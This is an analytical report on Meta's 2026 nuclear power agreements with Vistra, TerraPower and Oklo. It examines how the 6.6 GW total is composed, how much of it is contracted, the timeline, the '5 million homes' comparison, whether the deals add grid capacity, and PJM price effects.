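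Oklo has not said what a 75 MW Aurora will cost. When an analyst asked in March, DeWitte said the figure was still changing as the company bought parts for Idaho, sometimes paying extra for speed. He argued that Aurora can avoid much of the usual expense of nuclear construction because most of its parts can come from ordinary industrial suppliers. Low-pressure sodium systems make that easier, but sodium equipment has its own specialist requirements. Oklo will not have good evidence on cost until it has built at least one plant.

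The $3.1 billion that Oklo held in September would cover about a third of the $9 billion, and the company has other uses for it. It is paying for the Idaho reactor and plans a fuel recycling center in Tennessee that could cost up to $1.68 billion. It raised $2.3 billion by selling shares in the first nine months of 2026, but it cannot count on investors to keep buying at that rate.

DeWitte told investors in August that outside capital could fund a larger share of future plants. Lenders will want a customer who has agreed to buy the power at a known price, which the prepayment agreement does not appear to provide. Meta has good reason to wait for results from Idaho before signing a 20-year contract. If both Meta and the lenders wait until 2029, Oklo will have to pay for the early construction in Ohio with its own money or miss its 2030 target.

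## How is the total of 6.6 gigawatts by 2035 made up?

Meta announced the total in January 2026 and listed the projects behind it, but does not appear to have published how they add up. Figures that the three suppliers released the same day sum to about 6.6 GW. Vistra is selling 2,176 MW of existing output and 433 MW from uprates. TerraPower put each of its eight possible Natrium reactors at 345 MW, and Oklo (2026) gave 1.2 GW as the full size of its Ohio campus.

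2,176 + 433 + (8 × 345) + 1,200 = 6,569 MW

That rounds to 6.6 GW. The rounder numbers in Meta's announcement add up to 6.5 GW, because Meta wrote only "more than 2.1 GW" for the existing output of the two Ohio plants.

### What Meta left out

The 6.6 GW total excludes the extra output that the Natrium plants could briefly deliver from storage, which Meta listed separately as "an additional 1.2 GW of built-in storage". Including it would have brought the total to 7.8 GW, but Meta was right to leave it out, since storage only moves output from one hour to another.

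Oklo's campus is also 1.2 GW. Adding either 1.2 GW figure to Vistra's 2.6 GW and TerraPower's 2.8 GW gives 6.6 GW, so the arithmetic doesn't show which one Meta used. But Meta presented the total as covering its projects with Vistra, TerraPower and Oklo, so it must include Oklo's reactors.

The Clinton plant in Illinois is also missing, because Meta signed that agreement seven months earlier. With Clinton's 1,121 MW the total would be:

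6,569 + 1,121 = 7,690 MW, or 7.7 GW

Meta included Constellation, Clinton's owner, when it called itself "one of the most significant corporate purchasers of nuclear energy in American history". Adding Clinton brings the total from 6.6 GW to 7.7 GW, but Meta gets only clean-energy certificates from that plant. Including it also raises the share of existing output from 33% to 42%.

Meta did not count the existing 1,872 MW of the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania toward the 6.6 GW, although it says it is helping to extend the plant's life. If it had, it could have announced that it was "supporting" 8.4 GW.

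### How firm is each part?

The 6,569 MW includes reactors that have run for decades and planned reactors that have no site. This table sorts the capacity by what Meta has publicly agreed to.

| Status | Project | Capacity (MW) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing output under contract | Perry and Davis-Besse | 2,176 | 33% |
| Uprates under contract | Perry, Davis-Besse and Beaver Valley | 433 | 7% |
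| New units with early funding | TerraPower's first two reactors | 690 | 11% |
| New units with early funding | Oklo's Ohio campus | 1,200 | 18% |
| Energy rights only | Up to six more TerraPower reactors | 2,070 | 32% |
| **Total** | | **6,569** | **100%** |

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.)

Meta has announced power purchase agreements for 2,609 MW, or 40% of the total. The existing output is more certain than the rest, which depends on uprates that Vistra still has to carry out.

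The table is generous to Oklo, because Meta's prepayment is meant for the 150 MW first phase. Meta may have reserved power from the other 1,050 MW, but nothing public shows that it is paying to develop those 14 reactors. If they move into the same group as TerraPower's six later units, the picture changes:

- Under contract: 2,609 MW, or 40%
- Early funding for specific units: 840 MW, or 13%
- Later units that depend on further decisions: 3,120 MW, or 47%

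Under the public terms, nearly half of the 6.6 GW is therefore capacity that Meta has neither contracted to buy nor directly paid to develop. It may still get built. If Oklo's first two reactors work well, the next 14 will be much easier to finance, and TerraPower's later reactors will likewise be easier to finance if its first ones work well. But the main decisions about this capacity have yet to be made, and most of them probably won't be made before the end of the decade.

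By location, about 3,670 MW, or 56% of the total, is in Ohio, where Meta has its Prometheus data center, and another 140 MW is in Pennsylvania. The remaining 2,760 MW, all from TerraPower, has no announced location, so the grid it would supply is not publicly known.

### "Up to", "supporting" and "new and existing"

In January 2026, Meta said it was "supporting up to 6.6 GW of new and existing clean energy by 2035". This is accurate, but each qualification in it is broad.

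Meta's total of "up to" 6.6 GW is the sum of the largest possible results from all three companies. It includes energy from "up to six" further TerraPower Natrium units, to which Meta has rights, and the "up to" 1.2 GW that Oklo plans. Meta's statement would still be true if TerraPower and Oklo never opened a reactor for Meta and it received only 2.6 GW in 2035.

In Meta's announcement, "supporting" covers buying a plant's output for 20 years, paying for early engineering, and holding a right that Meta may never use. Meta is more specific later in the announcement, where it describes a purchase only in the case of Vistra, saying it "will purchase" energy from Vistra's plants. It says it will provide funding that "supports the development" of two Natrium units, and that its partnership with Oklo "helps advance the development" of the Ohio campus.

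Meta uses the phrase "new and existing" to group decades-old plants with reactors planned for the 2030s, without giving the proportions. Vistra said that more than 15% of the capacity in its own contracts would be new (433 of 2,609 MW is just under 17%). For the whole 6.6 GW, the new share would be 67%, but nine-tenths of that new capacity is reactors that nobody has started building. The other tenth is the uprates.

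"By 2035" is also slightly imprecise, since strictly it could mean before 2035 begins. The calculations below use the end of 2035, which gives TerraPower an extra year for its last six units.

### How the total turned into a purchase

Some coverage dropped these qualifications. The clearest example is Rallies' *Meta Locks in 6.6GW of Nuclear Power Through 20-Year Deals*. Its full headline attributes the 20-year deals to Vistra, Oklo and TerraPower, but only the Vistra contracts have an announced 20-year term. The article's text includes "up to" but still describes the agreements as securing the power.

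CBS News' *Meta signs 3 deals for nuclear energy to power AI data centers* also described Meta as "securing enough energy" for a stated number of homes, although it quoted Meta's "up to" and "new and existing" a few paragraphs later. Latitude Media's *Meta strikes 6.6 GW nuclear deal to fuel its AI supercluster* is fairly careful, but its headline describes three deals as one and assigns the entire 6.6 GW to Prometheus, a 1-gigawatt cluster. Meta had written only that the projects would supply the grids that support its operations, "including" Prometheus.

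Trade reporters did somewhat better. Dalton (2026), in *Meta Announces 6.6 GW Of Nuclear Energy Projects To Power AI Revolution*, did not claim that Meta had secured the power, but left "up to" out of the headline and described all three suppliers as working on advanced nuclear technology, although Vistra's part of the deal is conventional reactors. Camacho (2026), in *Meta to support 6.6 GW of nuclear across 3 companies*, also left out "up to", but kept Meta's verb, "support", and described the package well as the "maintenance and creation" of capacity.

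The companies' announcements made this kind of mistake easy. TerraPower headlined its announcement as an agreement for eight plants and wrote "up to 8" only in the text. In Oklo's announcement, Meta's Urvi Parekh said that the agreement "enables the development of 1.2 gigawatts of nuclear energy", without "up to". Meta's own headline included "up to", next to the word "unlocking".

### Comparison with the request for 1 to 4 GW

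The new reactors in the January agreements add up to:

690 + 2,070 + 1,200 = 3,960 MW

This is 40 MW short of the top of the range that Meta set in December 2024. The other 2,609 MW comes from Vistra's plants and is mostly existing capacity. Uprates also add new capacity, so a reader could reasonably count them. That would bring the total new capacity to 4,393 MW, somewhat above the range.

Whether the agreements meet Meta's request depends on which capacity is counted. More than half of the 3,960 MW is energy rights. Without them, the new reactors total 1,890 MW, in the lower half of the requested range. The units that Meta's money is directly helping to develop total 840 MW, below the 1 GW minimum.

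The match with the 4 GW limit may be deliberate, since rights to six further Natrium units bring the total almost exactly to that figure and a seventh would have exceeded it. But eight units in all is also a natural choice for a developer planning plants in pairs, and Meta has not explained the number.

Meta is still well short of the request's original aim of adding capacity, because it has so far announced no purchase agreement for a new reactor. But the January agreements already count as a fair success under the looser wording of June 2025.

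### When the capacity is due

The table below puts each project at the end of the earliest year its developer or owner has announced. It includes only capacity counted in the 6.6 GW, so it excludes Clinton.

| End of year | Added during the year | Running total (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Perry's existing output, 1,268 MW | 1,268 |
| 2027 | Davis-Besse's existing output, 908 MW | 2,176 |
| 2028 | Nothing | 2,176 |
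| 2029 | Nothing | 2,176 |
| 2030 | Oklo's first phase, 150 MW | 2,326 |
| 2031 | Perry's uprate, 213 MW | 2,539 |
| 2032 | TerraPower's first two reactors, 690 MW, and one Vistra uprate | About 3,300 |
| 2033 | One Vistra uprate | About 3,375 |
| 2034 | The last Vistra uprate and the rest of Oklo's campus, 1,050 MW | 4,499 |
| 2035 | Six more TerraPower reactors, 2,070 MW | 6,569 |

Two of the totals are approximate because Vistra has not said how the 140 MW at Beaver Valley divides between the plant's two reactors, or when each will be uprated. Oklo plans to expand its campus in steps but has published no dates between the first phase and 2034. If it opened some of the other 14 reactors before 2034, the totals for 2031 to 2033 would be higher.

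Some of these dates are more reliable than others. In Vistra's *Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), from February, the company gave the months or quarters in which it expects to deliver, while Oklo and TerraPower gave only the earliest dates their first units might start. The first row still looked on course in August, when Pulse 2.0's *Vistra 94% of 2027 generation hedged*, a report on the company's results, noted that Vistra expected parts of the Meta contracts to start adding to its earnings in 2027. TerraPower has not moved its date for Meta either. After starting construction of its first plant in Wyoming in April, it still described the agreement as covering up to eight plants by 2035.

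On this schedule, Meta gets a third of the capacity by the end of 2027 and almost none of the rest until 2032. Nearly half of the total arrives in 2034 and 2035, although Oklo could bring some of that forward. **The total would reach 6.6 GW only at the very end of the period.**

This makes the existing plants more important than their 33% share suggests. Perry and Davis-Besse's existing output would supply nearly three-quarters of the energy from the January agreements through the end of 2035 if every project opens on the dates in the table, Oklo adds its later reactors evenly from 2031 to 2034, and all the plants have the same capacity factor. The six later Natrium units, almost a third of the 6.6 GW, would supply practically none because they would only just have opened.

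### Three illustrations for the end of 2035

The next table shows how much capacity Meta would have under three sets of assumptions. The figures are illustrations, and none of the companies has published such a forecast.

| Illustration | What has opened | Capacity (MW) | With Clinton (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted plants only | Vistra's existing output and all four uprates | 2,609 | 3,730 |
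| Some new reactors | The same, plus two Natrium units and five Auroras | 3,674 | 4,795 |
| Everything | The same, plus six more Natrium units and 11 more Auroras | 6,569 | 7,690 |

The contracted plants alone would give Meta 2.6 GW. This requires no new reactor and no further license extension before the end of 2035, since the first of the four current licenses to expire runs until 2036. Vistra would still have to finish the uprates, the last of which is due only a year before the 2035 cutoff. If it completed none, Meta would have 2.2 GW.

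**With only some of the new reactors, the total would be 3.7 GW.** This counts the two Natrium units that Meta is helping to develop and assumes five Auroras, the most that Oklo's contracts with Centrus would supply with fuel. These seven reactors would total 1,065 MW, just enough to meet the minimum in Meta's original request.

To reach the full 6.6 GW, TerraPower and Oklo would have to open 24 reactors between the start of 2030 and the end of 2035, or one every three months on average.

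The 6.6 GW total is also very sensitive to delay. If TerraPower's last six units were a year late and every other project were on time, Meta would have 4.5 GW at the end of 2035. Delays at Oklo would matter less, because one Natrium unit has the capacity of 4.6 Auroras. Removing five Auroras from the middle illustration would leave 3.3 GW, while removing the two Natrium units would leave 3.0 GW.

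Because the two developers still have so much to do, a total of 2.6 to 3.7 GW by 2035 looks much more likely than 6.6 GW. Even 3.7 GW would require both to open their first plants for Meta within about five years of their announced dates, which would be good by the standards of recent American reactor projects.

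## Where does the comparison with 5 million homes come from?

The comparison comes from news reports. Meta gave no number of homes in its announcement on 9 January 2026. Reporters converted the 6.6 GW themselves and got either 5 million or 5.4 million homes. Only the Associated Press explained its method, a rule of thumb that one gigawatt can power about 750,000 homes.

### Which report was first?

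The earliest time-stamped comparison puts the figure at 5.4 million homes, not 5 million. At 6:33 a.m., Camacho wrote in E&E News that 6.6 GW was equivalent to the power consumption of 5.4 million homes, but gave no source or calculation.

Two news agencies used the 5 million figure the same day. In *Meta signs multi-gigawatt nuclear deals to power AI data centres*, Wade and Griffin reported for Bloomberg that the agreements could exceed 6 GW, "enough to power a city of about five million homes". They gave no method either. Michelle Chapman's AP story gave "about 5 million homes" in its first sentence and the rule of thumb further down. Chapman called the rule "a general industry standard for utilities" but did not say who had set it.

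It isn't clear which agency was first, because the versions of their stories on The Edge Singapore and CBS News don't include a time of day. Other outlets soon repeated the number, and by 9:57 that evening it was in a subheading of CoStar News' *Meta leans into nuclear deals as firms chase energy for AI* (2026).

Bloomberg had used the same rule thirteen months earlier, when Meta asked developers for proposals. *Meta Seeks New Nuclear Reactors to Run US Data Centers* (Bloomberg Government, 2024) described a commercial reactor of about 1 GW as enough for 750,000 typical homes. Bloomberg probably reused the rule in January, but AP could have taken it from many sources, since it is in common use.

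### Three ways to calculate the number

The calculations below are reconstructions, except that AP published the rule behind the first one.

**The rule of thumb.** This takes one step:

6.6 GW × 750,000 homes per GW = 4.95 million homes

**Yearly energy.** A more careful method divides the electricity the plants would produce in a year by the amount an average home buys. The US nuclear fleet's capacity factor averaged about 92% from 2023 to 2025, so the plants would produce:

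6.6 GW × 8,760 hours × 0.92 = 53.2 TWh

The Energy Information Administration (EIA) reports in *2024 Average Monthly Bill* that the country's 143 million residential customers bought an average of 863 kWh a month, or 10,356 kWh a year. Dividing 53.2 TWh by that yearly average gives 5.1 million homes.

The 2024 average is the last in its series because EIA has discontinued the report that included it, *Electric Sales, Revenue, and Average Price* (2025). A rough check suggests that the 2025 average was similar. EIA's *Use of electricity* puts sales to homes that year at 1.51 trillion kWh. Dividing that by the number of residential customers in 2024 gives about 10,550 kWh per customer. The true 2025 average is probably a little lower, since the number of customers grows every year.

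Assuming the plants run at full power all year, instead of applying a capacity factor, raises the calculated output to 57.8 TWh. EIA's *How much electricity does an American home use?* gives an average of 10,791 kWh per home for 2022. Dividing the output by that average gives 5.36 million homes, which rounds to Camacho's 5.4 million.

The next table repeats both energy calculations for three years. The 2023 average comes from EIA's *2023 Average Monthly Bill- Residential*.

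| Year of household average | kWh per home | Homes at a 92% capacity factor | Homes at full power all year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,791 | 4.9 million | 5.4 million |
| 2023 | 10,260 | 5.2 million | 5.6 million |
| 2024 | 10,356 | 5.1 million | 5.6 million |

If E&E based its figure on 2022 average household use and assumed the reactors always run at full power, the figure ignores refueling shutdowns and is about 9% too high. But the match doesn't prove that E&E used this method. Ohio homes used an average of 9,732 kWh in 2023, less than the national average. Dividing the reactors' annual output by that number also gives 5.4 million homes, even at the nuclear fleet's 2024 capacity factor of 90.8%.

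None of these calculations subtracts the electricity lost on the way to customers. In 2024, about 5% of the US power supply was lost or unaccounted for, according to EIA. Subtracting that share from the 5.1 million homes leaves 4.9 million, so "about 5 million" is still accurate.

### Why the rule works for nuclear power

The rule of thumb and the energy calculation agree because they are nearly the same calculation. At a 92% capacity factor, 1 GW produces 8.06 TWh a year. Divided among 750,000 homes, that is about 10,750 kWh each, very close to the 2022 average per home.

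The rule therefore works only for a plant that runs almost all the time. At last year's national capacity factors and the 2024 household average, a gigawatt of wind turbines would generate as much electricity in a year as about 286,000 homes use, and a gigawatt of solar panels would generate enough for about 203,000. AP's "general industry standard" would overstate the solar figure almost fourfold.

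The rule is now slightly low for nuclear plants, because the average home bought less electricity in 2024 than in 2022. At the 2024 average, a gigawatt would cover about 778,000 homes. *US Nuclear Operators Pursue Reactor Uprates as AI Electricity Demand Surges*, a Newsroom America report from October 2026, said the uprates that Constellation is planning with Google would cover roughly 700,000 homes. Corio (2026), in *Why we're backing America's existing nuclear plants*, gives their capacity as 890 MW, so the report's figure is equivalent to about 787,000 homes per gigawatt, close to the 2024 figure.

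### How many homes each part represents

AP's rule can also divide the 5 million among the projects.

| Part of the 6.6 GW | Capacity (MW) | Homes at 750,000 per GW |
|---|---|---|
| Existing output of Perry and Davis-Besse | 2,176 | 1.6 million |
| Vistra's uprates | 433 | 325,000 |
| TerraPower's first two reactors | 690 | 520,000 |
| Up to six more TerraPower reactors | 2,070 | 1.6 million |
| Oklo's Ohio campus | 1,200 | 900,000 |
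| **Total** | **6,569** | **4.9 million** |

The output Meta has contracted to buy from Vistra equals the electricity use of about 2.0 million homes. All the new capacity, including the uprates, equals the use of about 3.3 million homes, but only the uprates, equivalent to 325,000 homes, are under a purchase contract. Oklo's first phase of 150 MW would account for about 110,000 homes.

Meta is more likely to have 2.6 to 3.7 GW by the end of 2035, which would match the electricity use of 2.0 to 2.8 million homes, roughly half of the 5 million in the headline comparison.

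### Homes don't use power evenly

"Enough to power" 5 million homes means that the plants' production over a year matches those homes' use over a year. The plants could not supply the homes on their own, because production has to match use on the grid at every moment.

Seasons alone would cause a shortage. The average home used 3,184 kWh from July to September 2024 and 2,333 kWh from October to December, according to EIA. Spread over the 92 days of each quarter, 5 million homes would need:

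- **July to September:** 7.2 GW on average
- **October to December:** 5.3 GW on average

In summer, then, 6.6 GW would not be enough for 5 million homes even with every reactor at full power. Household use varies more by month than by quarter. EIA's *Monthly household site electricity consumption in the United States* (2025), which reports a survey of homes' energy use in 2020, gives averages per home equivalent to about 1,200 kWh in July and 700 kWh in April.

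Household electricity use also changes through the day. It is low while people sleep and usually highest in the early evening, when they come home, cook and turn up the air conditioning. If each home drew 2.5 kW at that hour on a hot day, five million homes would need 12.5 GW, nearly twice what the plants could deliver. Other generators would have to cover the difference. At four in the morning, the nuclear plants would probably produce more than the homes needed.

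The weather also changes the yearly average. Homes bought 7.9% more electricity in August 2026 than in August 2025, according to EIA's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026), and most states had hotter weather. A run of hot summers would reduce the number of homes that 6.6 GW could match, even if the plants' output stayed the same.

Location makes a bigger difference. In 2022 the average customer bought 14,774 kWh in Louisiana and 6,178 kWh in Hawaii. The same 53.2 TWh would match 3.6 million homes at Louisiana's average or 8.6 million at Hawaii's. Rooftop solar panels explain part of the gap, because EIA counts only what customers buy from a utility, not what they generate and use themselves. In 2020 the average Hawaiian household used 7,976 kWh but bought only about 6,400 kWh.

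### A city is more than its homes

Bloomberg's version, "a city of about five million homes", is the least accurate, because a city also has offices, shops, hospitals, factories and trains. Households bought 37.3% of the electricity that US utilities and other suppliers sold in 2025. If a city used power in the same proportions as the country, 6.6 GW of nuclear capacity could power a city of about 1.9 million homes, while New York, the largest US city, has fewer than 4 million.

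The EIA expects commercial customers, which include data centers, to use more electricity than homes in 2026 for the first time on record, according to Reuters' *US power use to beat record highs in 2026 and 2027* (2026). From January to August, they still used slightly less, at 1,041 TWh compared with 1,060 TWh for homes.

The 6.6 GW would generate 53.2 TWh a year, equal to about 3.5% of the electricity that US homes bought in 2025 and 1.3% of the 4,200 TWh that the whole country used.

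### The power is for data centers

Meta is buying electricity to match its data centers' consumption, so the deals do not set aside power for 5 million homes. Households will still use some of the plants' output, because it all goes onto the shared grid.

That demand can also be counted in homes. Epoch AI projects that Prometheus will have 1,022 MW of computers in 2028, which would use as much electricity in a year as about 860,000 average homes, not counting cooling. Meta is also building Hyperion, a data center in rural Louisiana that may grow to 5 GW, according to Wade and Griffin. Running at 5 GW around the clock, Hyperion would use 43.8 TWh a year, the same as 4.2 million average homes. All Louisiana households together bought about 32 TWh in 2023. At least three gas plants are due to power Hyperion, so the nuclear deals would not supply it directly, but its size shows how quickly data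 centers could use up an amount of power that sounds enormous when reporters count it in homes.

The 5 million figure also includes power that homes and businesses already use. About 1.6 million of those homes represent the existing output of Perry and Davis-Besse, which Meta's contracts don't make available to any additional homes.

### When the comparison is useful

Few readers know how much a gigawatt is, and the number of homes gives them the right order of magnitude. The comparison is most informative alongside a real place such as Ohio, where 5.1 million residential customers bought just under 50 TWh of electricity in 2023. If every project opened, the plants would produce slightly more than that in a typical year.

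The comparison with homes also lets readers compare different kinds of power plant, provided that the writer calculates it from yearly energy output. A careful version for Meta's deals would be that the projects, if they all open, could produce as much electricity in a year as about 5 million average American homes buy.

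## Do the purchases add power to the grid?

Meta's purchases mostly won't add power to the grid before late 2031, when Vistra expects to finish its first uprate. Until then, the January agreements mainly change who buys the output of two plants that already run. Oklo's first reactors could start running sooner, but probably won't. After 2031 the uprates should add 433 MW, and TerraPower and Oklo could add much more if they build the reactors they plan.

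Energy buyers use the term "additionality" for whether a purchase causes power to exist that would not otherwise exist. In October 2024, Meta (2024) called additionality a "fundamental tenet" of its approach to renewable energy, by which it meant helping developers add new projects to the grid. Meta still calls it a "central principle" on its *Climate & Energy* page.

### How the three plants nearly closed

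In March 2018 FirstEnergy Solutions, a subsidiary of the Ohio utility company FirstEnergy, announced that it would close the Perry, Davis-Besse and Beaver Valley nuclear plants by 2021. Cheap natural gas had pushed down the price of electricity, and the subsidiary filed for bankruptcy days later. In July 2019 Ohio passed House Bill 6, which would have charged the state's electricity customers about $150 million a year to support Perry and Davis-Besse. The owner then canceled both closures, and in March 2020 it canceled Beaver Valley's too.

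That July, federal prosecutors charged the speaker of the Ohio House, Larry Householder, over a $60 million bribery scheme to pass the law. A jury convicted him in 2023. Ohio had already repealed the nuclear subsidy in March 2021, before the plants received any of it, and they kept running.

Stacey Doré, Vistra's strategy chief, said in January 2026 that "as recently as 2020" the three plants had been "on a path to retirement", according to Vistra. That was true of Beaver Valley until March 2020. The Ohio plants' retirement plans had been dropped in 2019 because of a subsidy that they never received, and the plants then ran for almost five years without it before Meta signed. Their near-closure shows that nuclear plants can fail financially when power prices are low, but it is little help in judging whether these three were in danger of closing in 2026.

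### The case that Meta's money adds power

The uprates are the best evidence that Meta's purchases from Vistra add power to the grid. PJM's capacity auction in July 2026 set prices for the year beginning in June 2028, less than two years ahead. Perry's uprate is due in late 2031, so Vistra has to commit money to it without knowing what capacity prices will be. A 20-year contract removes much of that risk.

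The auctions alone are also bringing in little new supply. PJM (2026) reported that only 525 MW of new plants and uprates cleared in July across its region. Uprates made up 208 MW of this, according to Utility Dive, and Vistra's 433 MW would be about twice that amount. Julia Hoos of Aurora Energy Research told Utility Dive that new generation needs "significantly more" than the current price to be worth building.

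PJM seems to agree that long contracts help. In June it began matching large customers with suppliers for deals that often last ten years or more, but it intended these deals to support new generation, storage or reductions in demand.

Vistra might have carried out some of the uprates without Meta. Other owners are already uprating reactors without Meta, and Vistra is considering an uprate at Comanche Peak, where it has no Meta contract. Still, it is reasonable to credit Meta with most of the 433 MW, because Vistra tied the projects to the contracts when it announced them.

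The case is simpler for the new reactors, because any that open will add new capacity. Meta's early money is already helping Oklo order fuel, but it covers only a small part of a reactor's cost, so Meta would share the credit with investors, lenders and taxpayers.

Ray Long, head of the American Council on Renewable Energy, told Latitude Media that deals like Meta's "reinforce grid reliability for all". Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, said the Vistra deal would "ultimately add more power to the grid", which is accurate if he meant the uprates.

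### Would the plants have kept running anyway?

Probably, at least until the early 2030s. Two things have changed since FirstEnergy Solutions wanted to close them.

Congress created a tax credit for existing reactors in 2022, and it lasts through 2032. A plant that meets the wage rules gets up to $15 per MWh. The credit shrinks by 80 cents for every dollar of revenue above $25, so it disappears at $43.75 (these figures are before adjustment for inflation). If a plant earned $30 per MWh from the market, the calculation would be:

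$15 − 0.8 × ($30 − $25) = $11

The plant would end up with $41. At recent prices the Ohio plants probably earn too much to get any credit, but the credit would protect their owner if prices fell.

The larger change is in what PJM pays for capacity. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) lists the auction prices below. The last column is each price multiplied by the existing 2,176 MW at Perry and Davis-Besse, before PJM's deduction for expected outages.

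| Year beginning in June | Price per MW per day | Yearly value for the two Ohio plants |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $28.92 | $23 million |
| 2025 | $269.92 | $214 million |
| 2026 | $329.17 | $261 million |
| 2027 | $333.44 | $265 million |
| 2028 | $325.00 | $258 million |

For a nuclear plant running at the national capacity factor, the latest price comes to almost $15 per MWh, up from about $1.30 in 2024. The increase is worth about $235 million a year, well above the $150 million that Ohio's politicians once thought the plants needed.

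So for now, the deal for 2,176 MW only changes who buys the power. If Meta had not signed, Vistra would have sold it to someone else.

The argument that Meta's purchases add power gets stronger later in the contract. The tax credit will have ended, and capacity prices may not stay high. Jefferies expects PJM to reform its auction, with "materially lower prices" as a result. Davis-Besse's license ends in 2037, so Vistra will have to spend money on the plant if it wants to run it for another 20 years. A guaranteed customer makes that spending easier to justify.

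If Davis-Besse ran at the national capacity factor, it would deliver about 77 TWh to Meta after its current license ends, a little over a fifth of all the existing output Meta is due to buy from the two plants. Even if Meta is credited with all of that, the current licenses already allow the rest, nearly four-fifths of the total.

### How data centers raise prices for other customers

PJM buys capacity for the whole region in one auction and normally pays every plant the price of the most expensive one it needs. When demand grows faster than supply, the price of all the capacity rises. A household in New Jersey then pays more even if it uses no more power than before.

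Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, estimates this effect by comparing each auction's results with what they would have been without existing and forecast data center demand. It attributed $6.3 billion of the July auction's $16.4 billion to data centers, according to *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (Howland, 2026). That is about $94 for each of the 67 million people PJM serves, although businesses and the data centers themselves pay part of it. The amount attributed to data centers over the last four auctions was $29.4 billion, or 46% of all charges, according to BTW Media.

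A price cap has kept these numbers down. PJM calculated that without the cap, the July price would have been nearly $555 per MW per day and the total cost $29.7 billion. Even at the cap, PJM bought 6,831 MW less than it needs to meet its reliability standard.

Buying power from an existing plant does nothing to ease that shortage. Suppose a grid has 100 GW of plants and 100 GW of demand. A new data center needs 1 GW and buys the whole output of an existing 1 GW plant. That leaves everyone else with 99 GW of plants for 100 GW of demand. If the data center had paid for a new 1 GW plant instead, they would still have 100 GW.

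This is why several critics want data centers to bring their own new supply. Joseph Bowring, the monitor's president, wants new data center demand either backed by generation or supplied through separate 15-year contracts. In late 2025 his company asked federal regulators to block new data centers from connecting until PJM had enough capacity for them. Claire Lang-Ree of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, similarly proposed in July that PJM exclude data centers from the auction if they have not brought their own new supply. By that standard, Meta could count Vistra's uprates and any new reactors, but not the existing output of Perry and Davis-Besse.

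Ryan Augsburger, president of the Ohio Manufacturers' Association, told Utility Dive that customers should pay for new generation instead of "overpaying the same legacy plants". He was criticizing PJM's auctions, but the complaint also applies to Meta's contracts.

Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) argue in *Full of Cold Air* that PJM's auction design, rather than data centers, is the main cause of the price increase. They estimate that errors in PJM's model cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their explanation and the monitor's can both be partly right, because a badly designed auction can make prices rise more for the same growth in demand.

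The monitor's estimate also includes data centers that may never open. In November the monitor joined state ratepayer advocates in asking PJM to delay the auction planned for this month until PJM removes data centers from the forecast (Howland (2026), in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

### What powers Prometheus until the uprates

Prometheus is already running, about five years before Perry's uprate. If its computers ran constantly at the levels Epoch AI projects, they would use about 38 TWh between now and the end of September 2031, not counting cooling. Vistra's four uprates together would take about 11 years to produce that much.

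Much of the power will come from the gas plants beside the data centers. A subsidiary of Williams, a natural gas company, builds and runs them, and a Meta affiliate called Sidecat uses the electricity. The Ohio Power Siting Board, which approves large power plants in the state, has permitted three and is considering a fourth.

| Gas plant | Capacity (MW) | Approved | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socrates South | 200 | June 2025 | Running since summer 2026 |
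| Socrates North | 200 | September 2025 | Due by the end of 2026 |
| Socrates the Younger | 250 | June 2026 | Due in the second half of 2028 |
| Neo | 500 | Awaiting a decision in late November 2026 | No date announced |

Gas Processing News' *OPSB approves construction of Licking County (U.S.) natural gas-fired power plant* (2025) and the Ohio Power Siting Board's *OPSB authorizes construction of Licking County power plant* (2025) report the approvals for the first two. Williams (2026) told investors in August that the next phase of Socrates was on track for this year. Socrates the Younger will also have 116 MW of batteries, according to Farm and Dairy's *Ohio Power Siting Board approves fifth natural gas power plant*. The board approved the plant at 250 MW, but four months earlier Argus Media's *Williams to supply gas, power to meet Ohio demand* (2026), which gives the 2028 date, had put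 it at 340 MW.

Gas plants can start running sooner. Socrates South went from its first filing to operation in 17 months, according to *Socrates South Shows the Benefits of Consumer-Regulated Electricity* (Fisher and Abi-Nader, 2026). Developers typically wait years for permission to connect a plant to PJM, but none of the Socrates plants connects to the grid.

The three approved plants total 650 MW, and Neo would bring that to 1,150 MW, more than the 1,022 MW that Epoch AI projects for Prometheus's computers in 2028. Meta would keep some turbines as spares, because part of the data center's supply has no grid connection to back it up. But gas could still provide most of the cluster's electricity.

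The Socrates plants may also stay in use for a long time, not only until the nuclear power arrives. Meta has a ten-year fixed-price contract for 440 MW from Socrates North and South, according to Industrial Info's *Williams grows legacy pipeline business and new power initiative*. Counted from 2026, it runs until 2036, after the last of Vistra's uprates is due. The contract for Socrates the Younger also lasts ten years, until 2038.

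Neo is the most contested of the four. Becker (2026) warned in *Tell the Ohio Power Siting Board*, an appeal to oppose the plant, that it could emit about 3.5 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. That is nearly twice the yearly emissions the Brattle Group expected from closing Clinton, though it looks like a maximum that assumes the plant runs almost all the time. Ohio's governor-elect, Amy Acton, campaigned on a "conditional moratorium" on data centers and takes office on 11 January. Thomas (2026) notes in *Ohio Regulators Just Approved a Data Center Gas Plant* that the siting board could approve Neo before then.

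The rest of the power comes from the PJM grid. In late August, Socrates South supplied at most 30% of the power the computers could use. In November 2025, Meta's affiliate and AEP Ohio, the local utility, proposed drawing more power from a substation built for Intel's delayed chip factories nearby. The arrangement would last from January 2026 through December 2028, according to WYSU's *Meta wants to draw power for unused New Albany electrical substation* (2025).

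A new customer on the grid does not make Perry or Davis-Besse produce more, because they already run at full power whenever they can. Operators usually meet extra demand by turning up gas and coal plants, even when the customer has a contract with a reactor.

### Does Meta pay the full costs?

In its January announcement, Meta wrote that "we pay the full costs for energy used by our data centers" so that consumers don't have to. On its climate page, it now makes the same claim about grid infrastructure. Whether this is true depends on which costs one counts.

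| Cost | Covered by the Vistra contracts? | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Meta uses | Yes, up to the contracted output | Meta |
| Capacity for Meta's own demand | Yes, up to the contracted amount | Meta |
| Local lines and substations | No | Mainly Meta, through the utility's charges |
| Regional transmission | No | Meta and other grid customers |
| Higher market prices caused by new demand | No | Everyone who buys at those prices |

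A power purchase agreement can protect the buyer from high capacity prices without protecting anyone else. PJM says that customers who have covered their needs through such contracts are "not exposed to the clearing prices in the auction". Vistra's plants still feed the public grid, so Meta also avoids the federal dispute over co-location.

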